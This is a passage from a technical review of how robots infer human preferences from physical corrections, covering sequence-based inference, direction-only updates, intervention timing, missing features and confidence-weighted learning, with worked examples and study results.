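The weights θ are probable if the person did nearly as well as anyone with those preferences could have done. If both the destination and the bag's shape matter to the person, even the best pair of pushes distorts the bag for a while, so the distortion is only weak evidence against weights that value both. Someone who didn't care about the shape would have had little reason to spend effort restoring it.

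Finding D_best takes the most computation, because the program has to choose both when and how to push. Li and colleagues sample the times at random and then optimise the pushes for each set of times. They do this before the task starts and store the answer for every candidate θ. During the task, the robot only computes D(θ) for the pushes it receives.

Nine people tested the method on two real Franka Emika Panda arms, with five attempts each. The robot had to pick the right weights from three candidates.

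| | Correct weights identified |
|---|---|
| Corrections judged as a sequence | 82.2% |
| Final trajectory only | 53.3% |
| Each correction judged separately | 31.1% |

Judging each push separately was no better than chance, since guessing at random would have been right a third of the time. The probability it gave the right answer often started high and fell as more pushes arrived. In a simpler browser simulation, where 15 participants steered a single robot, looking at the final trajectory worked about as well as judging the sequence. The accuracy of the final-trajectory method fell sharply when participants had to steer two robots and keep them in formation.

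The gain is large, but the bag task was chosen because single pushes are misleading there, and the robot had only three candidate values of θ to choose from. With continuous weights, it would need stored answers for many more values. The stored answers also apply to only one initial plan, so a new task requires repeating the optimisation.

### Using only the direction of a push

The methods so far all use the size of the push, because a harder push deforms the trajectory further and changes the feature totals more. Size is difficult for people to judge. Almost any downward push helps when the mug is 20 centimetres too high, but a five-centimetre push overshoots when the mug is only one centimetre too high, and the robot then learns from the overshoot. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) showed this in a simulated pendulum. With larger corrections,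 the standard update rule brought the motion close to the target and then drove it away again after about 30 corrections. Corrections about a third smaller avoided this but made learning slow.

Jin and colleagues use only the direction. They assume that a small step in the direction of the push would lower the person's true cost:

−∇C · a > 0

Here a is the push and ∇C is the slope of the true cost at the robot's current motion. Half of all directions satisfy this condition, however close the robot's motion already is to the ideal. The push can also be somewhat clumsy. For example, a downward push that tips the cup slightly is still valid if the lower height reduces the cost more than the tilt increases it.

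The cost is a weighted sum of features, so its slope is linear in the weights too. The condition therefore becomes a linear inequality:

h · θ + b < 0

The robot can compute h and b from its own plan and the direction of the push. The number b comes from any part of the cost with a fixed weight, such as a penalty for missing the goal. The robot discards all weights on the wrong side of the boundary because they are inconsistent with the push. With two weights the boundary is a line, and with more it is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The boundary always passes through the robot's current guess, because the current plan is optimal for that guess and no small push could improve it.

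A small example shows the cut. A robot chooses a mug's height z and a sideways detour x around a laptop, both in units of ten centimetres, by minimising

θ₁z − θ₂(z + x) + (z − 3)² + x²

The weight θ₁ favours low paths, and θ₂ favours moving up or aside, away from the laptop. The last two terms keep the mug near its usual route. Both θ₁ and θ₂ lie between 0 and 4, and the person's true weights are θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 2.

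The robot starts with a guess of (2, 2), the middle of the square, and plans a height of 3 and a detour of 1. The person wants the mug at 2.5 and pushes it down. Lowering it from 3 reduces the cost only if θ₁ is larger than θ₂, so the robot discards all other pairs. Its next guess is about (2.7, 1.3), which gives a detour of only 0.67. The person pushes the mug further aside. That reduces the cost only if θ₂ is above 1.33, so the robot discards another part of the square.

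```
laptop weight
 4.0 | d d d d d d d d d
 3.5 | d d d d d d d d #
 3.0 | d d d d d d d # #
 2.5 | d d d d d d # # #
 2.0 | d d d d d # T # #
 1.5 | d d d d # # # # #
 1.0 | d d d s s s s s s
 0.5 | d d s s s s s s s
 0.0 | d s s s s s s s s
     +------------------
       0   1   2   3   4   height weight

d  discarded after the downward push
s  discarded after the sideways push
#  still possible
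T  the person's true weights
```

Two pushes leave about 22 percent of the original area, and the robot's next guess is (3.1, 2.2). The robot only removed weights under which a push would have made things worse, so it didn't have to decide which feature the person had in mind. The pushes also didn't have to be the right size.

If a guess lies near the edge of the region, a correction might remove almost nothing. Jin and colleagues therefore place each guess at the centre of the largest ellipsoid (an ellipse, with two weights) that fits inside the remaining region. With five weights, their bound guarantees that each correction removes at least a fifth of the remaining volume. For a simulated two-joint arm, this meant at most 83 corrections to reach their chosen precision.

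The convergence proof assumes that the true cost is a weighted sum of the robot's features, that the true weights lie inside the initial region, and that the robot has an accurate, differentiable model of its own dynamics. It also assumes that each correction satisfies the direction condition, at least after the robot has averaged several pushes, and that all corrections aim at the same desired motion. Because the region never grows back, a bad correction that cuts on the wrong side removes the true weights permanently, whereas the older rule could recover with the next few pushes.

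Some weights can also remain uncertain even as the volume shrinks. If the person in the example only pushed the mug up or down, they would reveal the difference between the two weights but not their sizes. The region would narrow to a thin diagonal strip that has almost no area but could still be long.

Seventeen volunteers at Purdue University compared the method with the standard update rule in two simulated games. They steered a two-joint arm around an obstacle in one and flew a quadrotor through a gate in the other. They made corrections by pressing keys, and under the standard rule, how long they held a key set the size of the correction.

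| | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds, arm | 97.7% | 80.0% |
| Successful rounds, quadrotor | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round, arm | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Corrections per successful round, quadrotor | 3.3 | 12.2 |

People needed far fewer corrections than the worst-case bound, partly because the motion usually becomes acceptable well before the weights are accurate. One novice taught a real quadrotor to fly through a gate with three corrections. It is less clear how much of the advantage would carry over to a robot arm. Holding a key for the right length of time is a poor substitute for pushing an arm and feeling it resist, so the keyboard may have put the standard rule at a disadvantage. The comparison also covered only the rule that updates all features, not the one that updates a single feature.

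### The moment a person steps in

A push has a time as well as a size and a direction. A person pushes the robot after its motion stops seeming acceptable to them. In principle, the timing can help separate the reason for a correction from its side effects, because the reason must be something the robot was already doing before the person touched it.

Wang and colleagues studied what makes people intervene. They used recordings of 120 participants who each supervised a Kinova arm through 64 attempts to place a block in a matching hole. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed fixed plans, some of which led to the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. The recordings contained 3,585 corrections.

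The researchers trained a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, to predict whether and when a person would step in. One version received only a measure of the robot's path efficiency, which is close to what the noisily rational model would use. The second also received six other measurements, such as how directly the arm was heading for the goal and how early an observer could tell where it was going. The second version predicted interventions better, especially when the data included late ones. Leaving out path efficiency generally made its predictions worse, but no single measurement was decisive. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions, which suggests that people watch how the robot is moving more than how far it has left to go.

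People also differ from the usual model in when they step in. Wang and colleagues found in an earlier analysis that participants tended to intervene sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. An early correction is therefore not always a sign of a serious mistake.

Timing improved early guesses about the intended hole only when the researchers left out interventions in the last 10 percent of the planned motion. When they included those, adding timing made the estimate worse than using position and direction alone. In these late interventions, the person usually took hold of the gripper close to the hole, so its position already indicated which hole the person meant.

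Wang and Fitzgerald drew their comparisons from the same recordings. They used these preference pairs, in which one moment or motion should score higher than the other, to train a value function, which gives higher numbers to behaviour the person likes better. A correction supplies such pairs from both sides of the intervention:

- After it, the corrected motion should score higher than the motion the robot had planned. The researchers compared the two either as wholes or at 30 matching points along the way.
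- Before it, the score should fall as the intervention approaches. In one version each moment scores lower than the one before, and in another the score first rises to a peak and then drops.

The researchers tested the learned values on two tasks. The first, goal inference, is to work out where the person wanted the block. Its error is a KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the target ones and is zero for a perfect match. The second, forecasting, is to predict how many seconds remain until the person steps in. The table gives average errors from the stage at which the researchers chose their settings, with a small neural network as the value function.

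| Source of the preference pairs | Goal inference error | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole motions | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| After: matching points | **0.073** | 1.18 |
| Before: steady fall | 0.159 | **0.94** |
| Before: peak, then drop | 0.239 | 1.11 |

The motion after an intervention is more useful for inferring what the person wanted, and the motion before it for predicting when they will act. Comparing matching points worked much better than comparing whole motions, probably because averaging over the whole path hides where the two differ. The form of the value function mattered even more. Replacing the neural network with a weighted sum of the same seven measurements made the goal inference error for matching points more than 20 times as high, at 1.574.

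Wang and Fitzgerald then combined the steady-fall and matching-point versions by training a separate value function on each. The combination had the lowest goal inference error and the second-lowest forecasting error of the six methods in the final comparison. It did not differ significantly from the better of the two versions on either test, so its benefit is that one system does well at both goal inference and forecasting.

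The combination also beat a method adapted from MILE (*Model-based Intervention Learning*), which Korkmaz and Bıyık published in 2025. MILE models both what the person prefers and what they expect the robot to do. It assumes that they intervene when their preferred behaviour is better than the expected one by more than some threshold. The original learns policies, which are rules for choosing actions, so Wang and Fitzgerald rebuilt it with two value functions. Their version did significantly worse than the combination on both tests (p < 0.001), and its goal inference was even worse for people whose corrections were not in the training data. The combination showed no significant loss with new people. Because Wang and Fitzgerald tested only the rebuilt version, the result is limited evidence of how well the original would improve a robot's policy, which is the task it was designed for.

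When the researchers shuffled the order of the values before an intervention, forecasts became significantly worse for five of the six methods. So the forecasts depend on how the values change over time, not only on how high or low they are. But nobody has yet used these value functions to control a robot. Training also required the true goal of every correction, which a robot in a home would not have. The inferred goal was a block's position on a board, which is much simpler to know than how someone wants their coffee carried.

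### When the intended feature is missing

With all these methods, the robot can only explain a correction in terms of the features it has. In the earlier example, a person twists the gripper to level a mug and accidentally lowers it, but the robot has no feature for tilt. Height is the feature that changed most, so a robot that updates one feature at a time will update the weight on height, which the person didn't mean to change. A better guess at the whole intended trajectory wouldn't help either, because none of the feature totals include tilt.

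Tracking uncertainty can make matters worse. In a standard Kalman filter, the variance shrinks by the same amount whether or not the new evidence fits the estimate, so repeated attempts to level the mug would make the robot increasingly certain of its weight on height. A robot that judges the attempts as a sequence would still have to pick the best of its candidate weights, none of which applies to tilt. With directional corrections, the twist doesn't change the cost under any weights, so only the accidental lowering produces a cut, which may permanently remove the weights that described the person's actual preference about height.

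The arm game of Jin and colleagues is only an apparent exception. Participants taught the robot to avoid an obstacle for which it had no feature. This worked because its features, simple functions of the joint angles and motor effort, were flexible enough to produce a path around the obstacle. But the learned weights described that route rather than a general preference for avoiding obstacles, so the robot would still follow the same detour if someone moved the obstacle.

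The timing of a correction depends least on the feature list, because a person's decision to step in shows that something was wrong even when the robot cannot represent what it was. But timing does not supply the missing feature. Wang and colleagues' seven measurements describe the gripper's path and speed, so they would not change if a mug slowly tipped over while travelling along a perfect path.

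## How a missing feature makes the robot learn the wrong thing

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup too close to a person. The person pushes the arm away, but the robot has no feature for its distance from people. The push also happens to bring the arm a little nearer the table, so the robot learns to carry the cup low.

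### Three pushes away from the body

In an invented example, the arm's path has ten points between a fixed start and a fixed end. All of them are 0.6 metres above the table and 0.3 metres from the person, who wants the arm to stay at least 0.5 metres away. The robot's only features are height and speed. The speed feature is the sum of the squared distances between neighbouring points. Its weight is fixed at 27.5, and the weight on height starts at zero.

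The person's push moves all ten points 0.2 metres further away, as intended, but also lowers each by 0.1 metres, so the height total falls from 6.0 to 5.0. With α = 0.5, the standard update rule raises the weight on height by 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. The change in distance doesn't affect the update because no feature measures it. The robot replans, and the person sees that the arm is still too close and pushes again in the same way.

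| | Height weight | Average height (m) | Height in the middle (m) | Distance from the person (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| After one push | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| After two pushes | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| After three pushes | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

A fourth push would leave the middle of the path about 5 centimetres above the table, and a fifth would put it below the tabletop. If the person instead undoes the damage after the third push by lifting all ten points 0.3 metres, the height total rises by 3.0 and the weight returns to zero. After four corrections, the arm is back on its original path, still 0.3 metres from their body.

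### When a push leaves the other weights alone

A general condition for avoiding this kind of unintended learning follows from the update rule. It is an inference from the rule, not a published result. For a small push, the change in the weight of a known feature i is approximately

−α ∇Φᵢ(ξR) · μA⁻¹U

Here μA⁻¹U is the deformation that the push produces, and ∇Φᵢ describes how the feature's total changes as each point of the path moves. The weight stays the same only if the product of the two is zero, meaning the deformation doesn't change the feature's total.

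Each known feature adds one such equation, and a harmless push has to satisfy all of them. A push on a seven-joint arm consists of seven torques, so with two independent features, the harmless pushes form a five-dimensional slice of a seven-dimensional space. A push with any random error will almost certainly miss that slice. A small miss changes the weights only slightly, but in recordings from 12 people, Bobu and colleagues (2018) found that pushes meant for a feature the robot lacked still caused non-negligible changes in the totals of features it had.

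Even a perfectly level push may lower the gripper elsewhere on the path. The robot spreads the push along the path as changes in joint angles, and the same change can move the gripper sideways in one posture and downwards in another.

Accidental changes also happen with a complete feature list, but they do less harm. If the robot in the example had a feature for distance, its next plans would curve away from the person. The person would soon have the distance they wanted and could then correct the height. Without that feature, the person remains dissatisfied and keeps pushing, so the accidental changes accumulate. If each of nine pushes changes the height weight by 0.5, the net change is typically about 1.5 when the directions are random, but 4.5 when every push lowers the arm.

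### Why more corrections do not repair the error

The regret bound for coactive learning applies only when the robot has all the relevant features. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) proved the original bound in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* and showed that no algorithm can improve on its 1/√T rate in general.

Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2016), in *Coactive Critiquing*, extended the bound to a learner that has only some of the user's features:

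average regret ≤ constant / (f√T) + average of (ξₜ + ηₜ) / f

As before, f describes how helpful the feedback is, and ξₜ is how far the feedback in round t falls below that standard. The new term, ηₜ, is the part of the correction's benefit that comes from features the learner doesn't have.

Suppose the person in the example cares only about distance, and their cost is the total by which the ten points fall short of 0.5 metres. The original path has a cost of 10 × 0.2 = 2.0. Each push removes the whole shortfall, so f is 1 and ξₜ is zero. But height and speed capture none of this benefit, so ηₜ is 2.0 every time. After thousands of rounds, the first term of the bound is almost zero, but the bound is still about 2.0. The robot's actual regret is also 2.0, because its plans never move further from the person.

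In Teso and colleagues' method, the learner asks the user for a reason when no weights can rank every corrected option above the one it replaced, then adds the answer as a new feature. This test would not detect the problem in the first three pushes, since a large enough weight on height explains all of them. The corrections contradict each other only when the person lifts the arm again. An accidental change that is the same every time is therefore harder to detect than one that varies.

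### Why a probability distribution over weights does not help

A robot that keeps a full probability distribution over the weights can grow certain of a wrong one, just as a robot with a Kalman filter can. Suppose it considers three weights on height, −1, 0 and 1, and initially gives them equal probability. It assumes that a person can raise the height total by 1, leave it alone or lower it by 1, and it uses the noisily rational model with β = 1. A push that lowers the total then has a probability of 9 percent under the weight −1, 33 percent under 0 and 67 percent under 1. The robot updates its beliefs as follows:

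| | Weight −1 | Weight 0 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any push | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After one push | 8% | 31% | 61% |
| After two pushes | 1% | 20% | 79% |
| After three pushes | 0.2% | 11% | 89% |

The reason for this growing certainty is in Bayes' rule:

P(θ | push) = P(push | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(push | θ′) P(θ′)

The denominator sums over all the robot's candidates. Suppose the robot also takes the sideways part of the push into account, and under every candidate only one person in a thousand would push sideways like that. The numerator for each of the three candidates becomes a thousand times smaller, but so does the denominator, so the table stays the same. A very small denominator indicates that all the candidates predict the push badly, but the update uses the denominator only to make the probabilities add up to one.

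Bobu and colleagues (2018) say that such methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. Their remedy also estimates how well the robot's features explain a person's push.

### Too few features and too many

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared the effects of missing and superfluous features. In their model, a person who knows the true weights gives the robot an order at each step. The robot can either carry out the order or estimate the weights from all the orders so far and choose the action that is best under that estimate. Each step is independent of the next, so the robot has no reason to experiment.

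If the robot has a correct model and plans with its average belief about the weights, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. It does better when the person sometimes gives poor orders, because it can combine evidence from many orders.

The researchers then simulated robots with the wrong number of features. The person's preferences depended on ten features, and the robot chose among ten actions with randomly drawn feature values. A robot with extra features still outperformed one that followed every order, and it eventually gained the full advantage of acting on its own estimate. It also obeyed more often than it would have with the correct features. A robot with missing features obeyed less often than it should have, and it could do worse than one that followed every order.

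A robot with a missing feature can disobey an order because it follows orders only when some choice of weights on its features makes the ordered action the best one. For example, a robot that measures only height can prefer only the lowest or the highest path. If the person orders a path in between, perhaps because it keeps the arm away from them, the robot will disobey, whatever it has learned. Adding features increases the number of paths the robot can prefer.

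Milli and colleagues turned this into a safeguard. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, after each one, checks whether weights fitted to that order alone would have led it to the same action. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass, provided it uses the weights that make the order most probable. If the robot fails too often, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

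A robot arm could obey by following the deformed trajectory without changing any weights. The person in the example would then get the distance they wanted, at least for that motion. But the check could miss their problem if they always ask for the lowest available path, because a robot that models only height can explain every such order.

### What the proofs say about missing features

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) is the closest formal treatment of a robot with an incomplete feature list. It defines teaching risk. When the robot simply lacks some features, teaching risk is the length of the missing part of the person's weight vector, with the whole vector scaled to length 1. If the person's weights are 0.6 for height and 0.8 for distance, a robot without the distance feature has a teaching risk of 0.8.

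Suppose the robot matches all the feature totals it can measure. The difference in true cost between its behaviour and the person's is then at most

teaching risk × distance between the two full sets of feature totals

If two motions have the same height total but their distance totals differ by 2.0, their costs differ by 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6, and the robot cannot detect the difference.

Haug and colleagues also proved that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, no weights the robot can choose make the person's ideal behaviour optimal. The proof relies on a technical assumption about the shape of the set of possible behaviours. In their simplest example, an agent moves along a row of five cells that get better from left to right, but it can only detect whether it is in the middle cell. Demonstrating the best behaviour, going to the right-hand end, fits equally well with going to the left-hand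 end, which is the worst outcome. A teacher can avoid that outcome by demonstrating a less rewarding route that stays near the middle.

The simulations used grids with 100 features. Learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, but they often did well even when the risk was fairly high. The bound therefore describes the worst case and predicts typical performance poorly.

A missing feature can do more damage when it competes with the features the robot optimises. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world with limited resources, where reducing one desirable attribute always makes room for more of another. The paper proves that if an agent optimises only some of the attributes and settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. In the worked example, height and distance do not compete, so the arm stays at 0.3 metres.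 If passing closer to the person made the path even slightly smoother, the planner would move the arm closer.

### Wrong assumptions about the person

A robot can learn the wrong preference even when its feature list is complete. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) examined robots' mistakes about which actions a person could have taken. For example, someone in an armchair may be unable to push the robot's arm away without also pushing it down. If the robot assumes the person could have pushed the arm away without lowering it, it will interpret the lower path as a preference.

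The researchers simulated demonstrations in four small grid worlds with patches of lava and a goal. The true weights were always among the robot's candidates, so no feature was missing. They measured the extra cost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The median was zero for every kind of mistake, but the averages differed:

| Relation between the real and assumed options | Average extra cost | Largest extra cost |
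|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes all the real options and others, including a better one | 0.23 | 1.64 |
| Each set has options the other lacks, and only the robot's includes the best one | 2.06 | 24.73 |

The worst errors occurred when the person chose the best option they had, but it was the worst of the options the robot assumed they had. The robot then inferred the opposite of their preferences. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes this situation less likely.

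They also proved that harmful and helpful mistakes of this kind cancel out on average under two conditions. The person must choose the same thing from either set of options, and each pair of sets must be as likely as the same pair with the person's and robot's sets swapped.

The robot's model of how preferences lead to behaviour may also be wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) determines which errors still allow a learner with unlimited data to recover the right preferences. A learner that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error. The noisily rational model tolerates a wrong β. It also leads to the right optimal behaviour if people have some chance of choosing any action but are most likely to choose the best ones. None of the standard models tolerates a mistake about how actions change the world or how heavily the person discounts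 the future.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the possible error as a distance between reward functions, from 0 to 1. They proved that for every continuous model of behaviour, including the noisily rational one, arbitrarily small deviations from the model can remove any guarantee that the error is below 1. If the standard models are even slightly wrong about discounting or the effects of actions, they cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. These results show that some reward function leads to a large error, but not that most do.

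Both papers assume that the true reward function is in the set the learner searches, so they do not cover missing features. The result about small deviations also may not apply to a robot with a short feature list, because the proof requires the set to contain every reward function of a certain size. Skalse and Abate note that a smaller set might avoid some of their negative results, as long as it still contains the true reward function. A short feature list may therefore make the robot less sensitive to errors about human behaviour, but only if it includes everything the person cares about.

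### The cost of listing every feature

Simulations by Milli and colleagues suggest that giving the robot too many features is better than giving it too few. But the researchers drew the feature values independently, and the robot could learn from a long series of orders. A household robot gets only a few corrections, and its features often change together.

The regret bound for coactive learning gives an idea of how much more data a longer list of features requires. Its constant is proportional to the largest possible length of the vector of feature totals. If every total lies between −1 and 1, that length grows with the square root of the number of features. A list ten times as long then needs ten times as many corrections for the same guarantee, even if the person cares about none of the added features. Lists also grow quickly when preferences depend on combinations of properties, since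 ten properties have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Teso and colleagues point out that such a long list makes learning harder and still leaves out any criterion that nobody anticipated.

Features that change together cause errors that more data from the same room cannot fix. Suppose the robot in the example now has one feature that measures how far the arm falls short of 0.5 metres from the person, and another that measures its distance from the opposite wall. The first push lowers both totals by 2.0, so both weights rise by 1.0. The arm moves away from the person, and the robot appears to have learned correctly. But if the person later sits beside that wall, the wall feature pulls the arm towards them as strongly as the other feature pushes it away.

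*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports experiments with distractor features, which correlate with the reward but do not cause it. With distractors, an agent that optimised the learned reward behaved much less like the examples the reward was learned from. A robot that adds a feature after every unexplained correction runs a similar risk. According to *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a growing list of features can introduce spurious correlations and cause the robot to learn the wrong things later.

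Even a complete list of features would not guarantee good behaviour. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell but gives the agent an objective that includes every attribute people care about. Under certain conditions, that objective can still be catastrophic by human standards.

Some recent methods try to make longer lists of features manageable by asking people for more information. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that people may not give a clear signal about each feature, even when the robot has all the relevant ones. Its method identifies the features that received too little guidance and requests demonstrations that target them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also aims to clarify features that the person's teaching left unclear, and assumes that the robot already has a set of candidate features. With either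 method, a robot that knows only height and speed would not ask about its distance from the person.

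## Detecting that no known feature explains a correction

Someone who wants a robot to carry a cup lower will push it roughly straight down. If they push hard to the side and the cup drops only slightly, they probably wanted something other than a lower cup. Bobu and colleagues (2018) turned this into a test a robot can run during a task. If a much smaller push would have changed the known features by the same amount, the person was probably correcting something the robot doesn't measure, and the robot should learn little from the push. Bobu and colleagues (2020) extended the method to full demonstrations and found two situations where it fails.

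### Measuring wasted effort

As in the 2017 method, the robot computes the deformed trajectory ξH from the push u and its planned trajectory ξR, then measures the change in the feature totals, Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR). Next, it searches for u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same totals:

minimise ‖u*‖² subject to Φ(ξR + μA⁻¹U*) = Φ(ξH)

Here U* contains the push u* at the current point and zero everywhere else. The person's actual push meets the condition too, so u* is never larger than u. The difference between their squared sizes is the wasted effort, which determines the robot's confidence:

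β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of independent directions in which a person can push, which is seven for the torques on a seven-joint arm. As before, λ is the penalty on effort.

Suppose a person can push in only two directions, sideways and down, so k = 2. Let λ = 1, and let height be the robot's only feature. For any push with a downward component of 1, the smallest push with the same effect on height is u* = (0, 1).

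| Push (sideways, down) | ‖u‖² | Wasted effort | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 10 | 9 | 0.11 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.1, 1) | 1.01 | 0.01 | 100 |

All four pushes lower the cup equally, so the 2017 rule would raise the height weight by the same amount each time. The push of (2, 1) resembles the earlier example in which a person moved the arm 0.2 metres away from their body and accidentally lowered it by 0.1 metres. Its low β is a sign that the person may not have cared about height.

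The formula for β comes from the noisily rational model. In the full model, the probability of a push depends on both θ and β, which take too long to estimate together while the arm is moving. Bobu and colleagues therefore assume that the person first decides which feature totals to aim for and then chooses a push that achieves them. The robot only has to compare pushes that lead to the same totals. θ·Φ is equal for all of them, so it cancels out and only the effort remains.

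To get a probability, the robot still needs a sum over all the pushes with that effect. Laplace's method, applied around u*, gives

P(u | β) ≈ constant × β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

A larger β increases the middle factor, because a careful person's pushes cluster tightly around the best one. If the person wasted effort, a larger β also shrinks the exponential. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives k/(2β) = λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²), which rearranges to the formula for β.

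β therefore depends on how hard the person pushes as well as on the direction. Pushes of (0.3, 0.1) and (3, 1) have the same direction, but their β values are 11 and 0.11. Pushes of (0.1, 1) and (1, 10) also share a direction, but their β values are 100 and 1. So a gentle, mostly sideways push can look better explained than a firm push almost straight down. The gentle push does limited harm because it barely changes the feature totals, but the robot may learn too little from the firm one.

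### Scaling the weight update

The formula doesn't say how high β must be before the robot should trust a push. Bobu and colleagues set this with recorded corrections from people whom they had told which feature to correct. They computed β for each push and fitted two curves for each feature, one for corrections that the robot's features could explain and one for corrections they could not. For a new push, the robot compares the heights of the two curves:

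p = P(β | explained) / (P(β | explained) + P(β | unexplained))

If a value of β is three times as probable among explained corrections as among unexplained ones, p is 75 percent. This calibration also makes the choice of λ unimportant, as long as the robot uses the same value throughout, because λ scales every estimate of β equally.

The robot then multiplies the 2017 update by a number w between 0 and 1:

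θnew = θold − αw(Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR))

With ΔΦ for the change in the feature totals, w is

w = p exp(−θnew·ΔΦ) / (p exp(−θnew·ΔΦ) + (1 − p) N(ΔΦ))

N is a bell curve centred on zero that describes how probable each accidental change is when the person was correcting something else. Because θnew appears on both sides, the robot has to solve the equation numerically. If p is 1, the result is the 2017 rule, and if p is 0, the weights don't change.

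Between these extremes, w can be very different from p. Suppose the height weight starts at zero, α is 0.5, and a push lowers the height total by 1.0. The 2017 rule would raise the weight by 0.5. If N(ΔΦ) = exp(−ΔΦ²)/√π, the new rule gives:

| Probability that the push is explained (p) | Increase in the height weight |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.02 |

Even when p is 50 percent, the robot makes almost 90 percent of the full update, because an accidental change of 1.0 is improbable under this bell curve. If the push had lowered the total by 2.0, the robot would have made 97 percent of the full update with p at only 5 percent. The width of the curve therefore has to match the size of the changes people make by accident. Bobu and colleagues (2020) note that the robot learns from everything if the curve is much too narrow or much too wide. They set the width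 using the recorded corrections, and list the lack of an automatic way to set it as a limitation.

People often change several features with one push, so the robot estimates β separately for each feature. The same push can count as explained for height and unexplained for tilt. Unlike the one-feature-at-a-time rule, this method can update several weights or hardly change any.

### Tests with recorded and live corrections

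To collect calibration data, Bobu and colleagues (2018) asked 12 people to push a JACO arm as it carried a cup along a fixed path. The robot didn't learn during these runs. Each person pushed once per run to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or its angle. The researchers then computed β under different feature lists. The same push counted as explained if the list included the feature the person meant to change, and as unexplained if it didn't.

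Confidence was significantly higher for explained pushes than for unexplained ones (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). It was close to zero for unexplained pushes and varied widely for explained ones, since some people pushed more accurately than others.

The robot has to judge each push separately, so a difference in average β is not enough. An F-value of this size means that the distinction between explained and unexplained pushes accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in β, once other modelled differences are set aside. This may understate how informative β is, because a few very accurate pushes can have huge β values and dominate the variation. But the wide spread suggests that the robot will sometimes mistake a clumsy push on a known feature for an unexplained one.

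Another 12 people, none of whom had used this robot before, then corrected the arm while it was learning. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. For each kind of error, it had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Before each task, participants saw the robot's original path and the desired path. When the feature was missing, the researchers also told them to correct any unwanted changes to the rest of the motion.

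The baseline was the 2017 rule, which treats every push as equally reliable. Regret here means the difference in feature totals between the robot's motion and the desired motion.

| | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated confidence (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less with estimated confidence (p = 0.0025) |

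In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated confidence (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of whether the robot had completed the task (p = 0.348) and understood what they wanted (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly between the methods. This makes sense because estimating confidence can stop a robot from lowering the cup when the person wanted it level, but cannot teach the robot to level it.

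The study is good evidence that the method reduces unintended learning under the conditions the researchers had calibrated it for. The objects and the person stayed in the same places throughout, and the corrections concerned features that the calibration had also covered. In a home, the robot would meet new features and layouts, and nobody would label the pushes it received as explained or unexplained. The researchers had also aimed for 60 updates a second, but replanning took longer, so the robot had to finish its update after each push before it could respond to another.

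### The cost of distrusting clumsy people

A robot that discounts inefficient pushes may also discount useful corrections from someone who pushes inaccurately. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested this rule in tasks where the robot had all the relevant features. They warn that the robot may learn nothing from someone whose corrections are very noisy.

StROL adds a term to the standard update so that a wider range of pushes moves the weights in the right direction. Before the task, a neural network learns this term from simulated people who push imprecisely and whose preferences come from a list the designers consider likely. The robot then tries to work out what a clumsy push was meant to do, instead of reducing the push's effect.

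Twelve people taught a Franka arm three ways to carry a cup near a plate and a pitcher. They spent less time correcting the arm with StROL than with the confidence-based rule or the one-feature-at-a-time rule, and the final motions had lower regret (p < 0.05 for both measures). With the two older rules, some people corrected the arm for a long time without success, and others gave up after a few pushes.

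The comparison favoured StROL in two ways. Its training had included the desired behaviour for two of the three tasks, and no feature was missing, so the confidence-based rule had no chance to prevent the errors it was designed for. In a driving simulation, StROL also lost its advantage over the confidence-based rule when people were much noisier and more biased than those in its training (p = 0.98). The results still show that a cautious rule can perform worse when no feature is missing, so a designer who is sure the feature list is complete has little reason to use one.

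### Estimating confidence from demonstrations

With demonstrations, the robot can do its calculations after the person has finished, so it doesn't need the shortcut that separates β from θ. Bobu and colleagues (2020) gave the robot a joint belief, which assigns a probability to every combination of θ and β:

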